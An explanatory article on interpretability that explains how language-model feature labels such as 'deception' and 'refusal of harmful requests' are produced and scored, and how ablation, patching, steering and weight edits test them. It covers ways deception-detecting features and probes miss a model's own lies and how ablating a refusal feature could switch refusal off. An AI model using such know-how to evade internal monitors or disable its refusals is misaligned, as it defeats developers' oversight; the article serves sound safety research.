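# When a feature label is good enough to steer or edit a model's safety behaviour

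## What is a feature label, and how is one made?

A feature label is a short description, such as "deception" or "legal language", that someone attaches to one component of a language model's internal state. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, write these labels to interpret what a model is doing. If the component labelled "deception" is active, the model may be processing something related to deception. Researchers also use labels to change a model, by amplifying, suppressing or removing the labelled component and expecting behaviour to shift in the way the label suggests. This interests safety researchers because a component that could be used to control lying or the refusal of harmful requests would let a developer correct that behaviour without retraining the model.

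Nearly all labels come from observation. Somebody notes which texts a component is active on and names the component after them. A label based only on such observation, with no intervention on the model, is a correlational label.

### What a label names

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. That list is the activation. The layers share a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as a running sum:

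new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention block moves information between tokens, and the MLP is a set of neurons that processes each token separately. Because the model builds its state by addition, a researcher can also add a vector to that state, and the later layers will process it with the rest.

A single neuron, one number in the list, can be hard to label. One neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and no short name covers all of those. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call this polysemanticity and say the suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a direction in activation space. A direction is a fixed vector,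 and its dot product with an activation measures how strongly the corresponding property is present. A list of *n* numbers has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but far more fit if they can overlap slightly, and the overlap does little harm as long as few of them are active at once.

Researchers usually look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network that they train separately on a large sample of activations from one place in the model. Given an activation x, it computes

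f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list f, called the code, and the ReLU function replaces every negative entry with zero. The second line, the decoder, computes the reconstruction x̂ as the sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … plus a constant, where each direction dᵢ is a column of W_dec. Almost all the terms fᵢdᵢ are zero. Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² together with a penalty on the code, typically the sum of its entries, that drives most of them to zero. The directions form a dictionary, and each entry in it is a feature. *DECODE* (2026), a work on diagnosing failed labels, gives the usual dictionary size as 16,384 to 262,144 features.

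A feature therefore consists of a number fᵢ, which records how active it is on a given token, and a direction dᵢ, which it contributes to the reconstruction. Labels nearly always describe fᵢ, but most interventions move the model's activations along dᵢ. Training links the two only by requiring the reconstruction to be close to x.

An SAE's reconstruction x̂ always differs from the original activation x by some error e, so x = x̂ + e, and the model uses the information in that error. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE. The model's performance at predicting text fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. So even a complete set of correct labels would cover only part of what the model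 computes with. Researchers can also label MLP neurons instead of SAE features. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred of these neurons, with their values taken before the MLP mixes them into its output, suffice to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. Labelling neurons poses much the same problem as labelling SAE features.

### Four routes to a label

In the oldest labelling method, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, sorts the passages by how strongly the feature responds, and writes down what the top ten or twenty have in common. This is quick and the labels are often persuasive, but they depend heavily on the researcher's own concepts. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the method produces plausible descriptions even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

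A model can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to read, so language models began writing the labels. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later work followed. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation, called an auto-label, of a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL, based on passages where the neuron was active. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no correlation. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reported labels for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of these labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

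That procedure is now history in its details, though its outline survives. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version for SAEs. They record activations over 10 million tokens of web text, show a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each with the active tokens marked, and ask it for a description. For scoring they prefer two cheaper tests to the token-by-token prediction of 2023, which goes by the name of simulation. In detection, a second model receives the label and a mixed set of excerpts and picks out those on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the label. Their reasoning is that an SAE feature is silent on nearly all text, so a good label should above all separate active passages from inactive ones. One common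 way to put a number on this is balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of active passages the scorer accepts + share of inactive passages it rejects)

Guessing gives 0.5.

A third route starts from a behaviour. The researcher collects two sets of texts, one with the behaviour and one without, averages each feature's activity over each set, and ranks the features by the difference. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, wanted to know why small chat models fall into the same philosophical vocabulary when someone asks them what fascinates them. They sorted 4,000 completions from one model into answers to such questions that used the vocabulary (A), answers that did not (B), and answers to practical requests such as soup recipes (C). Each feature then received the score

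sᵢ = ½ [ z(ā_A − ā_B)ᵢ + z(ā_A − ā_C)ᵢ ]

where ā is the average activity in a pool and z rescales the differences so that they are comparable across features. The top feature carried the label "philosophy of mind". The second comparison pool is a sensible precaution. With only A and C, a feature for questions about oneself could have ranked just as high as one for the vocabulary, because the ranking rewards anything that differs between the pools, tone and format included.

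The fourth route looks for the concept directly, without a dictionary. To find a "dishonesty" direction, for example, the difference-of-means method subtracts the average activation on honest answers from the average on dishonest ones and uses the resulting vector. Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns weights w and a threshold b such that, for an activation x, w·x + b is positive on dishonest answers and negative on honest ones. A common measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random dishonest answer above a random honest one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With either method, the direction takes its name from the training set, and nobody writes a description of it. Sharkey and colleagues advise using probes only to generate hypotheses, since a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

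All four routes run the same way: text goes in, activations come out, and the activations get a name.

### A high score with the wrong word

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a feature's label can differ from what a safety researcher wants it to mean. Suppose an SAE has a feature auto-labelled "deception", and someone counts how often it is active on three kinds of text.

| Text | Passages | Feature active | The label "deception" predicts |
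| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages about liars | 100 | 90 | active |
| Unrelated passages | 100 | 2 | inactive |
| Lies the model itself tells | 100 | 5 | active |

Detection scoring draws its passages from a corpus of text written by other people, which will include novels with swindlers in them and news reports of fraud, but hardly any text in which this model is lying to its user. The scorer is therefore tested only on the first two rows. It accepts 90 of the 92 passages on which the feature is active (97.8 per cent) and rejects 98 of the 108 on which the feature is inactive (90.7 per cent). Balanced accuracy is 0.94, which is excellent by any current standard.

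With the third row added, the scorer accepts 95 of 97 active passages but rejects only 98 of 203 inactive ones, and the score falls to 0.73. Even that overstates the label's accuracy, because the feature misses 95 in 100 of the model's own lies. Suppressing the feature would have no effect on those 95 lies, because it is already at zero on them.

The 0.94 score was calculated correctly, but "deception" can mean either a topic or an act, and the test included only the topic. A reader who cares about the act sees only the label and the score, and could wrongly conclude that the feature tracks the act. The narrower label "stories and reports about liars" would have scored the same on the corpus without misleading readers.

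### How labels fail as descriptions

Real labels go wrong in this way and several others, even before anyone uses them to control a model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events, or perhaps just opened with a date. Those from novels described people pulling documents and business cards from pockets and briefcases. Across four corpora, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

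More troubling still, two annotators agreed that the top ten sentences showed a pattern for 27 of 33 randomly drawn directions, compared with 20 of 25 neurons. For sets of ten randomly chosen sentences, they agreed on a pattern in only 4 of 29. Random directions show patterns partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction will resemble one another. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction means anything in particular. The researchers recommend testing on several datasets to address this, which takes little extra work.

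Top examples also mislead about weaker activity. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the most active passages are specific but do worse on passages where the feature is only mildly active. Labels written from the whole range of activity cover more but tend to become too broad to be useful. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives a case where a broad label failed completely. Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features, described a feature as web development instructions. Texts generated to fit that description did not activate the feature, while texts about the Dart programming language activated it strongly.

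Some features don't activate on every example of the concept they seem to detect. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE feature in the model Gemma-2-2B that looks like a detector for words starting with S. It detects them fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of activations that are correct with the share of S-words detected, and 1 is perfect), but it doesn't activate on "short". This happens because the training objective penalizes each active feature, and representing "short" with separate features for the word and its first letter would require two active features. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can fold the "starts with S" direction into the feature for "short" and leave the general feature off.

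They checked this by removing the "short" feature, which badly damaged the model's ability to name the token's first letter. Removing everything in the feature except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect. The feature pointed only about a fifth as much toward "starts with S" as the general feature did, but it was about five times as active on that token, so it contributed a similar amount.

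Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and found it in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested. Larger and sparser SAEs had more of it. They single out deceptive behaviour as a case where it matters. If an SAE has a general feature for deception and a narrower one for falsified invoices, the general feature may be off when the model reads a falsified invoice. Reading the general feature's top examples won't reveal this gap, because they show only where the feature is on.

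The scores catch such faults only in part. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features while varying the corpus, example passages, label-writing model and wording among equally reasonable choices. Average scores barely changed, but the scores of individual features changed a great deal. For three of the four scores they examined, the ten best features on one random draw of passages had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another draw from the same corpus. This was true even of detection, the most stable score overall. These scores are therefore an unreliable basis for choosing a single feature to steer with. A low score is also ambiguous, as *DECODE* notes, because the SAE may have learned a muddled feature or the label-writer may have described a clean one badly.

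Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, the passages where the feature is active are nearly always cropped around its peak, so the middle token is marked. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 500 features, against 0.838 for the language models that read the label. (The site does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code.) There was little sign that the models used this cue, and on passages cropped at random, one scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 with the true labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels do carry information. Still, a score of 0.84 means little without the score that a rule that ignores the label would get on the same items.

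### Testing the confident labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) is still the most direct audit of auto-labels. It drew 300 neurons at random from those whose GPT-4 explanations had scored 0.8 or more in the earlier 2023 work, the top 0.6 per cent, and tested the explanations in two ways.

The observational test checked whether each neuron was active on everything its label described, such as all the days of the week, and on nothing else. The researchers had a language model list things that fit the label and put them into sentences, and separately searched a corpus for whatever activated the neuron. They found that 64 per cent of the items that fitted the label activated the neuron, and 50 per cent of the items that activated the neuron fitted the label. The combined F1 was 0.56, and its correlation with the original score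 was −0.1, so within this top group a higher score did not mean a better label.

Labels with such scores can be this poor because the test hardly ever samples the cases where they are wrong. The original score used ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong half the time, but the score will reflect this only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in ten thousand contains it, the chance of that is about one in two thousand. The test misses the problem with the invented deception feature for the same reason.

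In the second test, an intervention, Huang and colleagues gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the values of certain neurons with the values they take when the year is 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. They chose the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's labels tied them to the concept, and compared the result with neurons chosen at random. On most tasks the two did about equally well. The only exception, a modest one, was labels for numbers. The researchers remark that a person using the labels to decide which neurons to edit would have done about as well by picking at random.

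A third set of neurons, chosen because their activity on the test inputs matched the relevant tokens, did far better than either of the others; in the first layer, the best-matching 20 per cent accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. That selection was also purely correlational, so the failure came from the step through a verbal label and its score, not from correlational evidence as such. They also found no task on which changing one neuron alone altered the model's behaviour, so using single neurons as the unit is probably part of the problem too.

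SAE features were meant to be better units, and for them the two kinds of evidence seem to be related, but only loosely. Paulo and colleagues scored descriptions of a feature's inputs by how well they predict its activity, and descriptions of its effects by how well they match the text a model writes under intervention. Across the features of one SAE, the two scores had a slight negative correlation. One feature made the model produce words related to reputation, but no simple description fit its inputs. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on research with SAEs, reports the converse. Agents often found features that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of those features steered the model reliably.

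### From reading to intervening

The interventions that researchers carry out on the strength of a label come in five main kinds.

- Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs: x becomes x + c·d, with the strength c chosen by the researcher.
- Clamping holds a feature at a chosen value whatever the input.
- Ablation removes a feature's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over some dataset.
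- Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, as Huang and colleagues did with the years.
- Weight editing changes the model's parameters themselves, so that the alteration persists in every later run.

Each of them can be used as an experiment, to find out what a feature does, or as a control, on the assumption that one already knows. Using it as a control requires more of a label than its makers promised. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that its own labels were "simply describing a correlation" and did not address a neuron's downstream effects. "Active when the text concerns deception" is a claim about inputs, whereas "responsible for the model's deceiving" is a claim about what would happen if the feature were different. Someone who suppresses a feature to make a model honest is relying on the second claim and needs a reason to infer it from the first.

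## What do ablation, patching and steering each show?

Checking whether a feature does what its label suggests requires changing the feature and running the model again, as ablation, patching and steering all do. The three methods test different claims, so a feature can pass one test and fail another, yet researchers often report a result from any one of them as causal evidence for the label. Sharkey and colleagues treat the description of a component as a hypothesis that needs separate validation. The right test then depends on whether the hypothesis is that the model needs the feature for the behaviour, that the feature is enough to produce the behaviour, or only that steering with the feature can produce it.

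An imaginary feature, with invented numbers, makes the differences easier to see. Suppose an SAE on the residual stream of a chat model has a feature auto-labelled "refusal of harmful requests". When a user asks how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door, the feature has the value 6 and the model refuses. When a user asks how to fit a new lock, the feature is at 0 and the model helps. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, so a simple measure of refusal is

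m = logit("Sorry") − logit("Sure")

On the lock-picking prompt m is +4, which makes "Sorry" about 55 times as likely as "Sure". On the lock-fitting prompt it is −4.

### Ablation and need

Ablation changes the activation x to

x′ = x − (f − a)·d

where f is the feature's value on this token, d is its direction and a is a replacement value. In zero ablation a is 0, in mean ablation it is the feature's average, and in resample ablation it is the feature's value on some other prompt. If m falls from +4 to below zero, the model stops refusing, and the researcher may infer that it needed the feature to refuse on this prompt.

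The choice of a matters because later layers process whatever value the researcher puts in. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning for most components, and they generally prefer values from a real run on another prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, classes zero ablation as out-of-distribution by construction, meaning that it puts the model in a state that ordinary inputs don't produce. This is less of a concern for an SAE feature, which is zero on nearly all text, so the three variants will often give almost the same result. But ablating the feature on a harmful request may still create a state the model never otherwise encounters, with every usual feature present except this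 one.

SAEs bring a further complication. A researcher who replaces x with an SAE reconstruction that lacks the feature, and compares the result with the original run, has removed two things: the feature and the reconstruction error. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this by comparing two reconstructions:

Δ = φ(x̂ − f·d) − φ(x̂)

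Here x̂ is the full reconstruction and φ is the rest of the model, up to the logits. Both terms leave out the reconstruction error, so the feature alone accounts for Δ.

A large drop in refusal is fairly easy to interpret. When nothing much happens, the model may not have needed the feature, or later layers may have made up for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed how large this compensation can be. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt they replaced the output of one layer with its output on other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the model's top answer in two ways:

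- The direct effect is the change when all the other components keep the values they had in the original run.
- The total effect is the change when later layers are free to respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, although damage to one layer should spread to the next and make the total at least as large. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than usual, and some late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer down, pushed less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found similar backup behaviour and suggested that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so would reward redundancy. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot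 explain the behaviour there.

Suppose the refusal feature contributes 5 to m. With everything else held fixed, ablating it takes m from +4 to −1, and the model complies. If later layers restore 70 per cent of the loss, m falls only to +2.5, and the model still refuses. The feature did produce the refusal in the ordinary run, but a researcher who sees only the second number might conclude that its label is wrong. It is worth measuring both effects, because the second number shows whether the intervention switches refusal off, while the direct effect is more informative for explaining the refusal. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers and left open whether later layers also compensate when individual features are ablated.

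### Patching in two directions

In patching, the replacement value comes from a second run that the researcher has chosen for comparison. For a direction v of length one, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the patch as

x_B′ = x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B)·v

where A is the run that supplies the value and B is the run that receives it. Everything in B at right angles to v stays as it was. For an SAE feature, the equivalent is to move its value in B to its value in A along d.

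By convention, the run that shows the behaviour is called "clean" and the run that doesn't is called "corrupted". Here the clean run uses the lock-picking prompt, which the model refuses. Patching from clean to corrupted, also called denoising, tests whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour. The researcher raises the feature from 0 to 6 while the model reads the question about fitting a lock. If m goes from −4 to +1, the model refuses a harmless request, so the feature was enough to restore refusal in that run. Patching from corrupted to clean, also called noising, tests whether the behaviour depends on the feature. It is resample ablation with a carefully chosen partner prompt.

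These two tests can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain using AND and OR gates. Suppose the model refuses only if one component signals a harmful topic and another signals a request for instructions, which makes an AND gate. Removing either signal from the clean run ends the refusal, but inserting just one into a run that has neither does nothing. Now suppose either signal can trigger refusal, which makes an OR gate. Inserting one is enough to cause refusal, but removing one from a run that has both changes nothing. Backup components of the kind McGrath and colleagues found behave much like an OR gate.

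For the refusal feature there are four possible outcomes.

| Removed from the lock-picking run | Inserted into the lock-fitting run | What it says about the label "refusal" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model complies | Model refuses | Needed and sufficient. On these prompts the label describes a working control in both directions. |
| Model complies | Model still helps | Needed but not sufficient. The feature may stand for one condition of refusal, such as a harmful topic, and the label is too broad. |
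| Model still refuses | Model refuses | Sufficient but not needed. The feature can trigger refusal, but so can something else. Suppressing it won't make the model comply. |
| Model still refuses | Model still helps | Neither. The feature may only track harmful requests, or it may be one of many that matter only together. |

The last row doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. Huang and colleagues could not change behaviour on any of their tasks by patching one neuron, but patching larger groups did change it. If three signals are present in the clean run and any one of them can trigger refusal, each will look unnecessary when a researcher removes it alone.

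Sufficiency is also easier to find near the output. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" forward, and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring that neuron's activation from the clean run is enough to restore the answer, because the activation already reflects the work of earlier layers. A feature that becomes active just before the model writes "Sorry" could pass the sufficiency test in the same way. "About to apologise" might then be a better label than "refusal of harmful requests", and the feature would reveal little about how the model recognised the harm.

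The choice of prompts limits the conclusion too. A patch can reveal only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. When both prompts are questions about locks, they differ mostly in harmfulness. If the harmless prompt were a request for a soup recipe, the patch would also pick up components related to doors, neighbours or crime. The result also holds only for prompts like those tested.

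The measure m rises when "Sorry" becomes more likely, but also when "Sure" becomes less likely. A patch that only damaged the model and made its predictions more even would move m from −4 towards 0, which would look like half a refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer's score as well as the difference between them.

### A patch that uses an idle pathway

Even a patch with exactly the intended effect may not have found the part of the model that normally produces it. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network of three hidden units. Given an input x, it computes

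h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit holds the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third passes the input to the output.

Suppose a researcher patches a run with input 1, using the value from a run with input 5 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't include the third unit. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, just as if the researcher had changed the input to 5. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected first unit and carries it over to the dormant second unit, which passes it to the output, something the second unit never does in an ordinary run.

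They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence introduced two people, say Mary and John, then named John again as the giver of an object and stopped before naming the recipient, so the right answer was "Mary". The model relies partly on whether the repeated name was introduced first or second. The researchers used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to look in one MLP layer for a direction that, when patched, would make the model answer with the wrong name. Earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task.

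Patching the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in logits, by 46.7 per cent on average. The reduction was only 13.5 per cent when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output. Patching the whole layer increased the preference by 8 per cent, although it should have had a large effect if the layer carried the position of the name. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which left nothing the model had learned in that layer.

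A direction in the residual stream after the same layer did much better. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 127.5 per cent after removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads cannot read. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because all information at that token position has to pass through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP layer. This is mildly reassuring for the imaginary refusal feature, which comes from a residual-stream SAE.

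Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes developers of the search method, disputed these conclusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object first to the definition of an illusion. In the three-unit network, even the direction (0, 0, 1), which picks out the unit the network actually uses, has a part that cannot affect the output. Without that part, by their calculation, the direction transmits only 20 per cent of the change. That figure holds only if the remaining part keeps its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length one, after which it transmits the whole change. But the corresponding part of the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also transmits the whole change, so the test cannot distinguish a good direction from a bad one in this small network.

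Wu and colleagues' objection to the size of the GPT-2 effect is stronger. The 46.7 per cent shift changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, against 74.8 per cent for the residual-stream direction. A model that lowered its probability for the right answer from 0.505 to 0.5025 would score about 50 per cent on the same measure without changing its behaviour. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, and that three shifts of that size would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction could simply make the model output one particular answer. The experiment with names used separate test sentences.

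The GPT-2 example is therefore weaker than the headline figure suggests, but the algebra is still correct, and a patch can work through a route that the model doesn't use in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues would call this a discovery about the network's geometry and reject the word "illusion", but the practical consequence for a label is much the same. A developer who only wants to trigger refusal might accept an unused route, but one who wants to monitor the feature or explain why the model refuses cannot rely on it. An easy check is to patch the whole component as well. If that has less effect than patching one direction inside it, there is reason to suspect that the patch works through an unused route.

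### Steering

Steering replaces x with x + c·d, and the strength c need not correspond to anything the model does by itself. Suppose the refusal feature never goes above 8 on ordinary text, and the model begins to refuse everything at c = 40. This shows that a push of that strength along d can produce refusals, but not that the model uses d when it refuses a harmful request. Patching gives stronger evidence because the value it inserts comes from a real run. Suppressing a feature by steering also differs from ablating it. If f = 6 and c = −10, the feature's direction receives the equivalent of −4, a value the SAE's code can never contain.

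A feature that steers a property well may be unnecessary for that property. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a tiny synthetic model that represented 32 known properties in eight dimensions. The model sometimes stored two properties in exactly opposite directions. An SAE feature could then align perfectly with one property, apart from its sign, but be active only when the opposite property was present. Ablating the feature had no effect on the first property because the feature was already inactive, but steering along it with the sign corrected still changed that property with high specificity. Bal found this in five opposed pairs. Evidence from real models is thin so far. An audit of a published SAE for GPT-2 Small found close matches for only seven of 83 concepts, and one of the seven was inactive when its concept was present.

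Conversely, the model may need a feature that makes a poor steering direction. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features from Gemma-2-2B across many contexts and found that the resulting changes in the logits rarely pointed in one consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as the country a city is in, had somewhat orderly effects. Features involved in copying a word from the prompt had scattered effects, as expected, since the copied word differs each time. Adding one fixed vector cannot reproduce an effect that depends so much on context.

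Later layers may also resist the push. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just added to the residual stream. Unlike the compensation that McGrath and colleagues studied, this happens in ordinary runs, without any ablation. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and the response was roughly linear. They suggest that this is why steering sometimes needs up to ten times a feature's highest natural value. They didn't test that explanation on steering itself, but it fits their finding that the correction starts to weaken once the contribution is more than doubled. If they are right, effective steering may often require values outside the model's normal range, where a change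 in behaviour is poor evidence about what the model does inside that range. (Strong steering can also degrade the text, which needs controls of its own.)

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Developers often want a permanent change, so they edit the model's weights. Causal tests could plausibly guide the edit by finding the layer that carries the information. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce.

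To locate each fact they used causal tracing, a form of clean-to-corrupted patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces it to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original MLP outputs at a few neighbouring layers, five in the main experiments, and measures how much of the probability returns:

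tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

A value of 1 means those layers fully restored the answer. To edit the facts, Hase and colleagues used ROME, which makes a small, targeted change to the output weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

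Contrary to the assumption, edits were not generally more successful at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8 per cent.

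ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation to predict. But the result also held for other measures of success, including whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it left similar facts alone. It was the same for a second dataset and a second model, and when the researchers located facts by setting representations to zero.

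They also tried to make the two tasks more alike. Besides inserting a false fact, they tried changing the answer to the one the model gave on the noised prompt, erasing a fact, strengthening a fact, and forcing the right answer from a noised prompt. Across four editing methods, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variance. The clearest positive relationship came from forcing the right answer under noise, which is almost the same task as tracing. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

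Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows which layers carry a fact during a run, while an edit can succeed anywhere that changing the weights overrides the fact, which may be many places. Makelov and colleagues later showed that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction in an MLP layer, and that this intervention can work through a dormant pathway whether or not the layer stores the fact. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the edit scores fell below 0.001. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

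The experiments covered short factual prompts, whole layers and models that are small by current standards, so locating a behaviour could still help with other kinds of edit. They show that evidence for one intervention may not carry over to another, even when both are causal and concern the same fact. If patching the refusal feature at one layer restores refusals, that is a reason to try a weight edit there. To learn whether that layer is the best place, the developer has to make the edit at several layers and compare the results.

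## Why can a feature that tracks a behaviour fail to control it?

Suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are equal in every text anyone has run through it. Three formulas for the output fit all the data:

| Formula | Output when x₁ = x₂ = 4 | Change when x₂ alone rises by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2·x₁ | 8 | 0 |
| 2·x₂ | 8 | +2 |
| 5·x₁ − 3·x₂ | 8 | −3 |

Whichever formula is true, x₂ correlates perfectly with the output and would get the same label. But raising x₂ may raise the output, lower it, or leave it unchanged. Any formula of the form a·x₁ + (2 − a)·x₂ fits the data equally well, and with such a formula, raising x₂ by 1 changes the output by 2 − a, which can be any number. The data therefore can't determine the size or sign of the effect, and more data of the same kind won't help. A text in which x₁ and x₂ differ would help, as would an experiment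 that changes only one of them.

### The general result

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the same problem can arise in a language model. Natural prompts show how the output depends on the activation only along directions in which activations vary between prompts. If steering or ablation moves the activation in another direction, observations from those prompts give no information about how the output will change.

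To put this in symbols, let H be the activation at every token after the first, and let F(H) be the output, which in their experiments is the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention replaces H with H + Δ(H), where Δ(H) is the edit. In steering the edit is the same on every prompt, while in ablation it is minus whatever the feature was contributing. The quantity they want to know is the attribution:

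α(Δ) = E[ Δ(H) · ∇F(H) ]

The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes as each number in the activation rises, and E is the average over prompts. So α is the average effect the edit would have if the output kept changing at its initial rate.

Now let V contain every direction that can be built from differences between naturally occurring activations. Choose a vector ζ perpendicular to V and some natural activation h₀, and define a rival model:

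F_ζ(h) = F(h) + ζ·(h − h₀)

For a natural activation h, the difference h − h₀ lies in V, so the extra term is zero and both models give the same output. Every correlation, probe weight and significance test computed from activations and outputs is therefore the same for both. But the attribution differs by ū·ζ, where ū is the average edit. If any part of ū lies outside V, ζ can be chosen to make that difference any number. In the two-number model, V is the direction (1, 1) and ζ is t·(1, −1). Starting from 2·x₁, t = −2 gives 2·x₂ and t = 3 gives 5·x₁ − 3·x₂.

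Most of the assumptions are mild. The later layers must compute a fixed, smooth function, the edit must leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and the observed target must be the model's own output, apart from rescaling and random noise. The proof depends most on the assumption that F_ζ is a possible model, meaning that nothing known in advance rules out an added linear term. Limiting how sharply the output can curve wouldn't rule it out, because a linear term has no curvature.

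In the experiments, more than 99.9 per cent of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside V. That figure depends heavily on the experimental design. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no group had more than eleven prompts, so V had at most ten dimensions. A corpus of millions of tokens would probably vary at least slightly in every direction, and the proposition would then leave nothing undetermined in principle.

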